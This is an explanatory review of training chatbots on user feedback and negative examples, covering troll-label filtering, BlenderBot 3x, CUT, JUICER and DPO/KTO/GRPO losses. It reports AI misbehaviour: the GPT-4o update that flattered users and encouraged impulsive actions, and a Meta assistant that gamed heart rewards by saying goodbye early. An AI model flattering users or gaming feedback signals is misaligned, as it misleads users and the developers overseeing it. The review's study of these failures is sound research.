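| Label mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Submit only unsafe text, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

*The figures are error rates on the correctly labelled test messages.*

Checking both users and single examples works because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others. Removing whole users, by itself, discards too many correct labels, since even the trolls in the main setting labelled a fifth of their messages correctly. For careless users, who label at random, checking single examples alone did as well as checking both.

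The filters failed against "gaslight trolls", Ju and colleagues' name for users who submit only subtle unsafe text and mark it safe. Every filter in the table made the classifier worse than no filter. The user-level filter caught 63% of these examples and removed no good ones, but the error rate still rose to 38%, so poor detection isn't the whole explanation. Ju and colleagues suspect part of the problem is that the data contains no correctly labelled examples of this kind of text. They also think the situation is realistic.

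Filtering also removes examples from honest users. In the main setting, the combined filter found 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were from trolls. The removal rule measures disagreement with a model trained on everyone's labels. Someone who sincerely wants shorter answers, or speaks a dialect that the model handles badly, will also often disagree with it. The simulation had no such users, because every helper shared the same correct labels.

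The results only partly apply to the three methods. Ju and colleagues trained a classifier, which most resembles Director's second output layer, and used very few examples. They did not train a chatbot on the filtered labels or repeat the cycle of collecting feedback and retraining, and they say it is unclear whether repeated cycles would compound errors or correct them.

### Raw and relabelled flags in BlenderBot 3x

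BlenderBot 3x provides the best evidence on real flags. Xu and colleagues used the user-level filter to clean user reactions before training a reward model on them, which raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Paid annotations helped more. In a separate series of tests, a reward model trained on only 1,931 annotations reached 82.5%, slightly higher than one trained on about 80,000 user reactions. Adding the user reactions to 19,312 annotations improved accuracy by only 0.1 points. But the test labels also came from paid annotators, so the measure favours a model trained on their judgements over one trained on what users wanted.

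The researchers then compared several ways of training the 3-billion-parameter chatbot. Their default reward model learned from annotations, user reactions and safety datasets.

| Training data added | Loss on bad replies | Rated good | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BlenderBot 3) | n/a | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Public dialogue datasets | CRINGE | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All users' messages | None | 79.0% | 15.27 |
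| All the bot's replies | None | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Replies with users' own thumbs | CRINGE | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Replies labelled by a reward model trained on users' thumbs | CRINGE | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Good replies only, chosen by the default reward model | None | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Good and bad replies, labelled by the default reward model | CRINGE | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, second round | CRINGE | 94.5% | 17.76 |

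*The lower rows also include the public dialogue datasets. "None" means that the model imitated all the added text.*

Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the share of replies rated good by 1.8 points over BlenderBot 3, but it lowered F1 overlap with expert-written answers by 1.3, to the lowest value in the table. Training on all of the bot's past replies, without using any feedback, gave a higher F1 and almost as large a share of replies rated good.

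Wrong flags are a likely cause, but not the only possible one, because relabelling changed the amount of training data as well as its accuracy. Users had reacted to fewer than 4% of the bot's replies, while a reward model could label all of them.

The row for the reward model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is the most informative about noise. This model used no paid annotations of the bot's conversations, yet it recovered most of the gain, with 89.5% of replies rated good and an F1 of 16.78. A classifier trained on many conflicting reactions can label a reply more reliably than any single reaction because it averages over them, and the same averaging should help Director. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of labelling more replies.

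With the default reward model's labels, training on the bad replies raised the rating by only 0.1 points but F1 by 0.84. F1 deserves some extra weight here because it compares replies with expert answers, which are independent of the reward model, whereas the rating came from the same reward model that selected the training replies. Xu and colleagues report no margin of error for either score.

The second round raised both scores again, but it added good and bad replies together, so it can't show which kind helped.

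### The 175-billion-parameter model

Xu and colleagues applied the same recipe to the full-size model, with three rounds of CRINGE training. Crowdworkers judged its replies in 213 conversations.

| Model | Good | Off topic | Nonsensical | Ignores last message | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| After one round | 88.7% | 1.3% | 6.0% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
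| After two rounds | 90.9% | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| After three rounds | 94.4% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The overall improvement of 9.1 points is too large to be due to chance, even if only one reply per conversation was judged. Under that assumption, though, the change from each round to the next would be within sampling error.

Because people made these judgements, the result doesn't depend on the reward model's scores for a model trained on its own labels. Besides the CRINGE loss, it does depend on several steps that reduce the number of wrong labels. The researchers discarded approved examples from users who had written unsafe messages, following Ju and colleagues. After finding that the reward model missed some faults, they added rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, and they accepted a label only if the reward model gave it a probability above 80%.

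The experiment also did not include a model trained on good replies alone. At 3 billion parameters, such a model almost matched the full method on the reward model's rating. So the 175-billion-parameter result is strong evidence for collecting and cleaning feedback, but it does little to show how much the negative examples contributed.

The improvement was more modest among users of the public website. Over 957 conversations with the new model, they liked 3.47% of its replies, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. They flagged more replies as "nonsensical" than before (0.52%, up from 0.38%), while the crowdworkers had found fewer. The numbers are small, so this difference could be noise, but the two groups may also mean different things by "nonsensical".

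### Thumbs in current assistants

Explicit feedback is still rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 0.6% of turns in a coding assistant. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 dislikes in some 40,000 conversations with a Chinese assistant, although users repeated requests more than 10,000 times in those conversations.

The best-known failure involving user feedback came from ratings that were probably sincere. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that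 this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem.

Users in a small trial before the release had also liked the new model, so the same bias in users' reactions may have affected both the training and the test meant to catch its effects. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Each change to the model had looked beneficial on its own, so it is unclear from OpenAI's account how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI later wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness.

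None of the filters described above would have helped much, because they detect users who disagree with the rest, and many users share a taste for flattery. Averaging thousands of likes will make a classifier learn that taste more accurately.

A year of data from another assistant supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for this had a higher-than-average thumbs-up rate.

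In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a more controlled study of Meta's assistant. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would add a heart to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies got one, and every other reply counted as a negative example, so most of the negatives were replies that nobody had objected to. They then trained three versions of the assistant, varying the weight on the predicted hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed.

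In a live trial, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. The larger weight also reduced the helpfulness score by 16%, compared with 4% for the small one. People often send a heart when they say goodbye, and the assistant learned to say goodbye too early. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in one conversation it repeated its farewell turn after turn.

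The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since users seldom reward an assistant for declining a request. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias, so they relied on the separate safety signal to counteract it. A developer who used the same data for unlikelihood or CRINGE training would penalise refusals that the assistant should give.

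Praise in the conversation itself can have the same fault. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that some users praised a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters to favour replies that had drawn praise and avoid those that had drawn complaints. On a benchmark of difficult requests, one model got worse, falling from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3 depending on the source of the conversations. The other barely changed with one source, from −19.0 to −18.8, and improved to 11.7 with the other. The feedback had been identified by a language model that found only 36% of it in a check against fully annotated conversations, which alone probably left many labels missing or wrong.

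### Complaints that reviewers miss

Replacing users' flags with a reviewer's judgement removes some of these errors, but it assumes the reviewer is right whenever the two disagree. Hong and colleagues tested that assumption for language models acting as reviewers. They gave 26 models 1,000 replies that users had reacted to well and 1,000 that had left users dissatisfied. The best model recognised 89.1% of the good replies and 61.5% of the bad ones, while the most lenient recognised 99.7% of the good replies and 11.6% of the bad ones. Many of the bad replies were too long, unengaging or insensitive, which the person who asked can notice more easily than a reviewer can.

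Hong and colleagues also trained a reward model on about 17,000 reactions from real users, without checking the labels. It recognised 72.4% of the bad replies, and its overall accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 75.3% for the best of the 26 models. Training on unchecked flags was therefore enough for it to predict users' reactions better than much larger general-purpose models. However, the test cases had passed quality checks, so the model may not be as accurate on all dislikes.

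Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a related weakness in how researchers measure the value of feedback. They inserted errors into good answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer twice, once with a complaint describing the fix and once without. In 205 cases, only the revision made with the complaint corrected the error. A stronger model that compared the two revisions preferred the correct one just 54.6% of the time. When a smaller model wrote the revisions, the stronger model preferred the correct one 80.9% of the time.

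With complaints from real users, the judge's success rates were 34% and 54%. These figures are less reliable because the automatic test for whether a revision solved the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations. Still, a developer who discards every flag that a judge model classifies as wrong will lose some of the most useful complaints, those about faults the judge can't detect.

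## How can a written complaint show which tokens to blame?

A thumbs-down on "Happy to help! A good small breed is the Saint Bernard" applies to every token in the reply. If the user writes "A Saint Bernard isn't small", any reader can tell that only the breed is wrong. A training program also has to link the complaint to particular tokens to make use of that detail. Most methods use the language model itself to do this. They add the complaint to the prompt and measure how the probability of each token in the reply changes.

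### Contrastive Unlikelihood Training

*Reasons to Reject?* introduced Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), which learns from instructions, replies and written judgements of those replies. It handles a flawed reply in four steps:

1. The model reads the instruction and the complaint, with a request for a reply that matches the complaint. It then computes the probability of each token in the flawed reply.
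2. It computes the probabilities again with fake praise in place of the complaint.
3. The training code marks a token as faulty if the complaint makes it clearly more likely than the praise does.
4. Faulty tokens get the unlikelihood loss and the rest get the likelihood loss, with neither judgement in the prompt.

The test in step 3 is

p_complaint > λ × p_praise

with λ set to 1.1 or 1.2. A higher λ marks fewer tokens. The penalty on a marked token is

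α × p_complaint^γ × [−log(1 − p)]

where p is its probability given the instruction alone. The extra factor makes the penalty larger for tokens that are very likely under the complaint. Here is how the test might work on the Saint Bernard reply, with invented probabilities and λ = 1.2:

| Token | With complaint | With praise | Ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | Likelihood |
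| "small" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | Unlikelihood |
| "Saint" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8.00 | Unlikelihood |
| "Bernard" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | Likelihood |

The test flags "Saint" but not "to", whose probability plain unlikelihood would sharply reduce. It misses "Bernard", but this does little harm, because a model that avoids "Saint" never reaches it. "Small" is a false alarm, because the word appears in the complaint and models tend to repeat words from their prompts.

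Because p_complaint can't exceed 1, the test never marks a token whose probability under praise is above 1/λ, which is 0.91 for λ = 1.1 and 0.83 for λ = 1.2. If a user wrongly complains that Paris isn't the capital of France, the test won't mark "Paris" if its probability under praise is above this limit. The test also misses any mistaken token whose probability is above the limit.

If the test misses a faulty token, the likelihood loss applies to that token and makes it more likely. Suppose "Saint" has probability 0.20 given the instruction alone, and α and γ are both 1. If the test marks "Saint", the downward push on its logit is 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. If the test misses it, the upward push is 0.80, which is ten times as large.

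### How well CUT worked

The main experiment used only 1,317 judgements, all on flawed replies. The researchers trained two 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, one without instruction training and one already trained as a chatbot. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared each model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model. TruthfulQA tested whether the models chose true statements over common misconceptions.

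| Training | Base: AlpacaEval wins | Base: TruthfulQA | Chatbot: AlpacaEval wins | Chatbot: TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 36.3% | 81.1% | 45.4% |
| Write the reply, then the judgement | 7.1% | 34.3% | 33.2% | 37.7% |
| Write the reply with the judgement in the prompt | 10.2% | 35.6% | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| Imitate a revised reply | 4.0% | 37.0% | 79.3% | 45.7% |
| Favour the revision over the original (DPO) | 3.1% | 41.8% | 83.2% | 51.5% |
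| CUT | 61.1% | 49.3% | 90.7% | 52.6% |

CUT did best throughout, but the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty itself contributed. When the researchers removed the losses in step 4, the chatbot's TruthfulQA score fell to 39.0%. They credit the unlikelihood loss with the difference, but they had also removed the likelihood loss on the unmarked tokens. A clearer test would keep that loss and ignore the marked tokens.

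In another version, the researchers applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of a flawed reply, and training failed to converge. Selecting tokens therefore matters, but they didn't compare their selection with a random one. In Welleck and colleagues' repetition experiments, penalising random tokens gave part of the benefit.

CUT can also learn from judgements of the model's own replies. In each round, the chatbot answered 1,000 instructions and GPT-4 judged the answers. The chatbot's AlpacaEval win rate rose to 91.7% after four rounds, then fell to 90.7% after the fifth. *Reasons to Reject?* concludes that judgements of a model's own replies are more effective than ready-made ones, but its results don't clearly support this. After the first round, the chatbot scored 89.8%, slightly below the 90.7% from the 1,317 ready-made judgements.

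The content of the judgements also mattered. CUT did worse with an existing set of GPT-4 judgements that mostly praised the replies than with new, more critical judgements of the same replies.

### JUICER: turning bad replies into good ones

*When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) uses complaints to rewrite bad replies. The researchers designed their system, JUICER, for a chatbot whose users seldom click a button but often explain in their next message what went wrong. To imitate this, they kept the ratings and corrections for only 20% of the FITS training replies, but kept all the written complaints.

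JUICER first trains a satisfaction classifier on the rated replies and uses it to label the others. A second model, the reply corrector, takes the conversation, the bad reply and the complaint and generates 60 possible replacements, from which the classifier picks the best. The chatbot then trains on the good replies and the replacements, and in some versions Director's classifier head also learns from the bad replies.

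Giving the satisfaction classifier the user's next message raised its balanced accuracy from about 75% to 96% on familiar FITS topics. On conversations from BlenderBot 3's public website, the same change raised it only from 56.6% to 59.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier had no training on those conversations, and the public, unlike the FITS crowdworkers, didn't have to explain each bad reply. JUICER may therefore work less well on a public chatbot than it did on FITS.

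| Training of BlenderBot 2 | Good replies | Rating out of 5 | F1, familiar topics | F1, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 3.09 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| The available human corrections | 39.4% | 2.89 | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 | 16.2 | 18.5 |
| JUICER with Director | 45.5% | 3.34 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| The same, sparing shared words | 47.8% | 3.25 | 16.7 | 17.6 |

*Crowdworkers judged the replies and rated the conversations.*

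Adding the bad replies through Director raised the share of good replies by 3.6 points over using the rewritten replies alone. It also raised the conversation rating but lowered F1 on new topics by 0.8. Shi and colleagues tested significance only against the original BlenderBot 2, so the extra gain from the negative examples is promising but uncertain.

The version of Director in the last row treats a word in a bad reply as wanted if it also appears in the corrected reply. Suppose the chatbot wrote "I like watermelons too! Have you heard of Harry Styles?" and the correction keeps the first sentence but replaces the second. The words in the first sentence then count as wanted. About 28% of the tokens in bad replies counted as wanted under this rule. The share of good replies rose by 2.3 points, but the conversation rating fell slightly. In a similar comparison without JUICER's filter for vague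 complaints, the gain was 0.9 points and the rating rose. The method is simple and doesn't depend on a model's interpretation of the complaint, but it needs a corrected reply.

### Scoring every token in hindsight

Several methods from 2026 compare probabilities as CUT does, but ask the model for a better reply instead of one that deserves the complaint. Faulty tokens should then become less likely when the complaint is in the prompt. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give each token the score

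log p(token | conversation, user's next message) − log p(token | conversation)

Training lowers the probability of tokens with negative scores and raises that of tokens with positive ones. If the complaint cuts the probability of "Saint" from 0.20 to 0.02, its score is log 0.1, or about −2.3. A token whose probability doesn't change scores zero, however likely it is. Mistakes to which the model gave a high probability can also get a negative score, provided that the complaint lowers that probability.

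The researchers trained on about 14,000 real conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. They used every follow-up message, without ratings or a separate judge. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a newer version of AlpacaEval, and also improved on tests of instruction following, writing, coding and knowledge. A 4-billion-parameter model rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult maths and coding prompts.

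Imitating the logged replies can't explain these gains, because the smaller model's AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9% when the researchers trained it to imitate them. Selecting conversations did help, since with a random sample of the same size the larger model reached only 50.7% and got slightly worse on the difficult prompts.

This is the strongest evidence that unedited complaints from real users can guide training token by token, although most of the gains are small. In the researchers' printed examples, nearly all the scores are close to zero when the next message is unrelated, such as a multiplication question after a request for an email. But Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

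*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) also scores the tokens that the model could have written instead. The feedback therefore influences which alternatives become more likely, whereas CRINGE samples alternatives without using the feedback. The largest improvement was in programming, where the feedback consists of error messages and failed tests. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 48.8% of competition problems, up from 27.9% before training. A standard reinforcement learning method, which gives every token in an attempt the same score, reached 41.2%.

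Scoring the 100 most likely tokens at each position worked better than scoring only one, and both worked better than giving the whole attempt a single score. But the feedback often included one of the model's own correct solutions. In a shorter run, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone and 48.3% with error messages and a correct solution. The method also did worse than standard reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was presumably too weak to make good use of the feedback.

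### Does the blame fall on the right tokens?

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, checked this directly. They collected wrong solutions to logic and maths problems, and had one language model mark the faulty sentences and two others confirm them. They then added either a correct solution or a written critique to the prompt, and compared how the model's predictions changed just after the first error with how they changed after correct sentences.

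With a correct solution added, a 1.7-billion-parameter model showed about the same change after the error as after correct sentences (between 0.17 standard deviations smaller and 0.14 larger). With a critique by GPT-5.2, the change after the error was 0.75 to 0.99 standard deviations larger, and the tokens the model had written became less likely. With the model's own critiques, the change was only 0.16 to 0.25 larger.

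The researchers also separated the effects of the two parts of a critique. Quoting the faulty sentence helped most in locating the error, while explaining what was wrong did most to lower the probability of the tokens. Quoting the sentence alone therefore helps the model find the problem but does little to change its answer.

The measurements cover only the 20 tokens after the faulty sentence. The critique often made words such as "Wait" and "But" the most likely choice among those tokens, so training on this signal may teach a model to notice a mistake after making it. That is useful in a long chain of reasoning, but a short chatbot reply may end before the model can correct itself.

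In a small training run, adding critiques to standard reinforcement learning raised accuracy on larger logic puzzles from 50.9% to about 56.4%. Putting correct solutions in the prompt instead raised it to 56.7%, and combining the two raised it to 60.6%. Correct solutions therefore helped training about as much as critiques did, even though they had been little help in locating errors in the earlier test. Finding the right tokens may matter less than it seems, at least on these puzzles.

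A critique's wording can also change which tokens get blamed. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that when a critique repeated an entire wrong step before correcting it, the model tended to copy the wrong step, and the faulty tokens gained probability. When the critique called a step correct without repeating it, the correct tokens lost probability. Their solution was to have the critic copy the correct steps and replace the wrong one without quoting it.

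With such critiques, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.8% on maths problems, compared with 30.6% when the prompt contained a reference solution. The test had only 30 problems, and the researchers reported each method's best result during training, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Their explanation for the copying rests on a few plotted examples. If it is right, the same copying should help CUT, which looks for tokens that the complaint makes more likely. If a user quoted the words that were wrong, CUT would catch them more easily, but the hindsight methods might reinforce them.

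### Vague and mistaken complaints

A complaint such as "You are talking nonsense!" marks a reply as bad but doesn't identify the fault. JUICER therefore filters out complaints that seem hard to act on. It compares the wording of each complaint with the chatbot's next reply, on the assumption that a similar reply means the chatbot understood the complaint. The filter kept about 62% of cases. Its benefit was small at best, as it raised F1 on new topics from 18.0 to 18.5 but lowered it on familiar ones from 16.4 to 16.2.

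Asking a language model for a more specific critique works only if the model can find the error. Maniparambil and colleagues gave critic models the correct solution and counted how often the critics quoted text within five sentences of a confirmed error. GPT-5.2 did so for 57% to 67% of the wrong solutions, depending on the task, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model did so for 18% to 21%. In one case, the smaller model listed five items as errors but described nearly all of them as correct.

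The CUT paper reports similar trouble with a 13-billion-parameter model trained to write judgements. One version of the model produced the complaint "The original answer 100 is incorrect. The correct answer should be 100." According to the paper, such judgements can make CUT penalise good tokens and reinforce faulty ones.

### When something is missing

Suppose someone asks how to treat a burn, and the chatbot gives sound advice but doesn't mention when to see a doctor. No token in the reply is wrong, so a method should penalise none of them, except perhaps the end-of-reply marker. Penalising the marker might make the reply longer, but it wouldn't teach the model what to add.

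A system that must blame some part of a reply may blame tokens that are fine. In *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a critique of a reply and labels phrases in the reply as good or poor. Each token in a good phrase gets a reward of +1, and each token in a poor phrase gets −1. In one example, the critique is that a summary leaves out a character's fear of rejection. The model labels "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor, although the critique contains no objection to either phrase.

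Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller model to write critiques and label phrases by itself. When it marked tokens as poor, its labels matched the reference labels 84% of the time on code but only 46% of the time on general questions, where it also missed 78% of the poor tokens. This is probably because a bug usually has a specific place in the code, while a complaint about an answer's tone or completeness may not apply to any particular phrase.

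To learn what an answer lacked, the model needs an example that contains it. JUICER gets one from its reply corrector. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model try again after reading the critique, then trains it to give the improved answer on the first attempt. In programming experiments by Hübotter and colleagues, imitating successful second attempts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 42.7%, while scoring the tokens of the first attempts raised it to 48.8%.

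*Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines the two approaches. It argues that only a few tokens in the original reply may reflect the correction, which leaves much of the feedback unused. Its method therefore also trains on replies that the model writes when given the feedback. These replies can include the missing advice about seeing a doctor, but only if the model has already learned it or the user included it in the complaint.

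## How do these losses compare with the preference and reinforcement methods that followed?

Later methods mostly judge a reply as a whole instead of penalising its tokens one at a time, and they measure it against a better reply or the model's earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. A frozen copy of the model from before this training, the reference model, provides a baseline. Each reply gets a score

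r = β × log(P / P_ref)

where P and P_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give the reply, and β is a setting, often 0.1. The loss is

DPO loss = log(1 + exp(r_flagged − r_preferred))

The CRINGE loss has the same form as the DPO loss, but it compares the logits of two tokens instead of the scores of two replies. CRINGE has to sample its alternative token from the model, while DPO uses a reply that someone has judged better.

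DPO lowers the flagged reply's log-probability and raises the preferred reply's, both with a weight of β × sigmoid(r_flagged − r_preferred). Both scores r start at zero, so with β at 0.1 the initial weight is 0.05. Once training has raised the preferred reply's log-probability by 10 and lowered the flagged one's by 20, the weight is about 0.005.

Pairs also help locate the fault. Suppose two replies both begin "Happy to help! A good small breed is the", and the flagged one continues with "Saint Bernard" and the preferred one with "Pug". The upward and downward pushes on the shared opening cancel exactly, but harmless words later in the flagged reply still get pushed down because their contexts differ. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it can also lower the preferred reply's probability, provided that the flagged one falls further.

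### Single labels and rewards

A user who only clicks thumbs-down doesn't supply a pair. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for single good-or-bad labels and named it after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For a flagged reply, let

s = sigmoid(β × (log(P / P_ref) − z))

where z estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. KTO lowers the reply's log-probability with a weight of λ × β × s × (1 − s), where λ sets how much flagged replies count. With β at 0.1 and λ at 1, the weight peaks at 0.025 when s is 0.5. It falls to about 0.005 if the reply's log-probability has moved 30 away from the baseline in either direction.

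KTO therefore largely ignores a flagged reply that training has made much more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such a flag may well be a mistake, but acknowledge that KTO could also ignore hard examples that matter. KTO lacks this protection against mistaken flags at the start of training, when s is 0.5 for every reply.

In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the model generates replies and a reward model or a checking program scores them. Training then raises or lowers each reply's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below a baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually trains a second network to estimate the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the average reward of several replies to the same prompt as the baseline, and divides the difference between each reward and that average by the standard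 deviation of the group's rewards.

If replies get a reward of 1 or 0 and a share c of the group is correct, GRPO gives each wrong reply an advantage of −√(c / (1 − c)). In a group of 16, this is −1 with 8 correct replies, −3.9 with 15 and −0.26 with one. GRPO therefore penalizes a wrong reply most on problems the model usually solves.

| Method | Push on a flagged token's logit | When the push fades |
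|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | p | The token becomes unlikely |
| CRINGE | p / (p + p_sampled) | The token falls far below the sampled alternative |
| DPO | β × sigmoid(r_flagged − r_preferred) × (1 − p) | The flagged reply falls behind the preferred one |
| KTO | λ × β × s × (1 − s) × (1 − p) | The reply moves far from the baseline in either direction |
| Policy gradient | size of the advantage × (1 − p) | The model stops generating the reply |

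*p is the flagged token's probability. PPO and GRPO also stop pushing on a token once its probability has fallen by a set share, often 20%, since the model generated the reply.*

DPO, KTO and policy gradients all lower log p, so they share the factor 1 − p with He and Glass's negative training. Unlike unlikelihood, they therefore push hardest on the least probable tokens in a flagged reply. The first factor, which is the same for every token in the reply, restrains the later methods.

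Policy gradients train on replies that the model has just generated, which further limits the push on some tokens. If the model samples a certain token with probability p and every reply containing it fails, the average push on that token is p × (1 − p) times the advantage, the same pattern as for minimising p itself. The push is therefore small for both rare and near-certain tokens, whereas with DPO on a fixed set of replies it is small only for near-certain ones.

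### What happens without a limit

Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline they called "unlikelihood", which raised the log-probability of preferred replies and lowered that of the others, with weights from 0.05 to 1 on the second term. When summarizing forum posts, the model mostly repeated the word "when". They blamed the unlimited penalty and left the baseline out of their summary and dialogue experiments. The baseline used the log p penalty from negative training instead of −log(1 − p), so its failure is no evidence against unlikelihood training as Welleck and colleagues defined it.

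KTO's ablations support the same conclusion. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With standard KTO, the model scored 52.6%. When they kept the weight on each reply constant, however far the reply's probability had moved, the score fell to 6.1%. When the weight could fade only after the model had learned the label, as DPO's does, the score was 43.2%, lower than the 46.3% before KTO training.

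Using single labels did not hurt performance in these experiments. In 214 comparisons for each method, people chose the KTO model's answer over the dataset's reference answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO. With another model, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good replies and increased the weight on the rest, and KTO still outperformed DPO. That is encouraging for developers who have many complaints and little praise, although the labels came from preference datasets rather than a public thumbs-down button.

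Ethayarajh and colleagues did not test unlikelihood or CRINGE. They cite a 2023 finding by Korbak and colleagues that unlikelihood did worse than a simpler method, which marks each training text as "good" or "bad" and, after training, asks the model for "good" text. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' own tests, that simpler method did worse than DPO on the larger models.

### Pairwise CRINGE

In 2023 Xu, Lee and colleagues adapted the CRINGE loss to pairs of replies. They first compute a margin, which is the preferred reply's log-probability minus the flagged one's, and then a gate:

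gate = sigmoid((b − margin) / τ)

Pairwise CRINGE loss = gate × (likelihood loss on the preferred reply + α × CRINGE loss on the flagged reply)

b sets how large the margin must be before the gate closes, and τ sets how gradually it closes. With b at 0 and τ at 1, the gate is 0.5 when the replies are equally likely and 0.05 when the preferred one is ahead by 3. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly therefore have little effect on training. Unlike DPO, the method needs no reference model.

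Training can reduce this loss by lowering the two losses in the brackets or by widening the margin, which closes the gate. Apart from scaling for length, the push on a flagged token's logit is

gate × α × q + gate × (1 − gate) × (loss in brackets / τ) × (1 − p)

where q is the token's share of the probability in the CRINGE comparison. The first term is the CRINGE push, and the second rises and falls like KTO's weight. Xu, Lee and colleagues got their best results with α between 0.005 and 0.01, so the second term may do much of the work. A gate that was either fully open or shut, and so had no gradient of its own, did worse.

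The first test was the GPT-2 repetition task, where one round of Pairwise CRINGE cut repeated three-token sequences from 15.2 to 1.39 per continuation and raised F1 from 11.65 to 12.36. One round of the original CRINGE loss had cut repeats slightly more but lowered F1. DPO reduced repetition about as much as Pairwise CRINGE, but its F1 was slightly lower after the second round.

The second test used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions. Xu, Lee and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on 10,000 demonstrations, and trained it on human preferences for another 10,000 instructions. For the second round, the model wrote four replies to each of 20,000 new instructions, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a new preference pair. A language model then compared the resulting answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model.

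| Training | Win rate, one round | Win rate, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36.7% | n/a |
| CRINGE, each pair split into a good and a bad reply | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Pairwise CRINGE, open-or-shut gate | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| PPO | 48.5% | n/a |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% |

*PPO generates new replies throughout training, so it has no separate rounds.*

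Pairwise CRINGE scored highest, but DPO gained more from a second round of training. After two rounds, Pairwise CRINGE led DPO by 1.1 points, or about nine prompts. Its lead over PPO and single-round DPO could therefore come mostly from the second round, which DPO can also use. The ablations don't show how much the token-level penalty contributed, because they include no run without the CRINGE term and no run trained only to imitate the preferred replies.

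These are 2023 results on a model that is very weak by today's standards, and Pairwise CRINGE did not become the standard method. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls DPO the most prominent method that skips the reward model. KTO is still used when outputs are labelled individually rather than compared in pairs, for instance in *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be more factual. Much of the research on mathematics and programming has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the training algorithm is usually GRPO.

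### Training only on wrong answers

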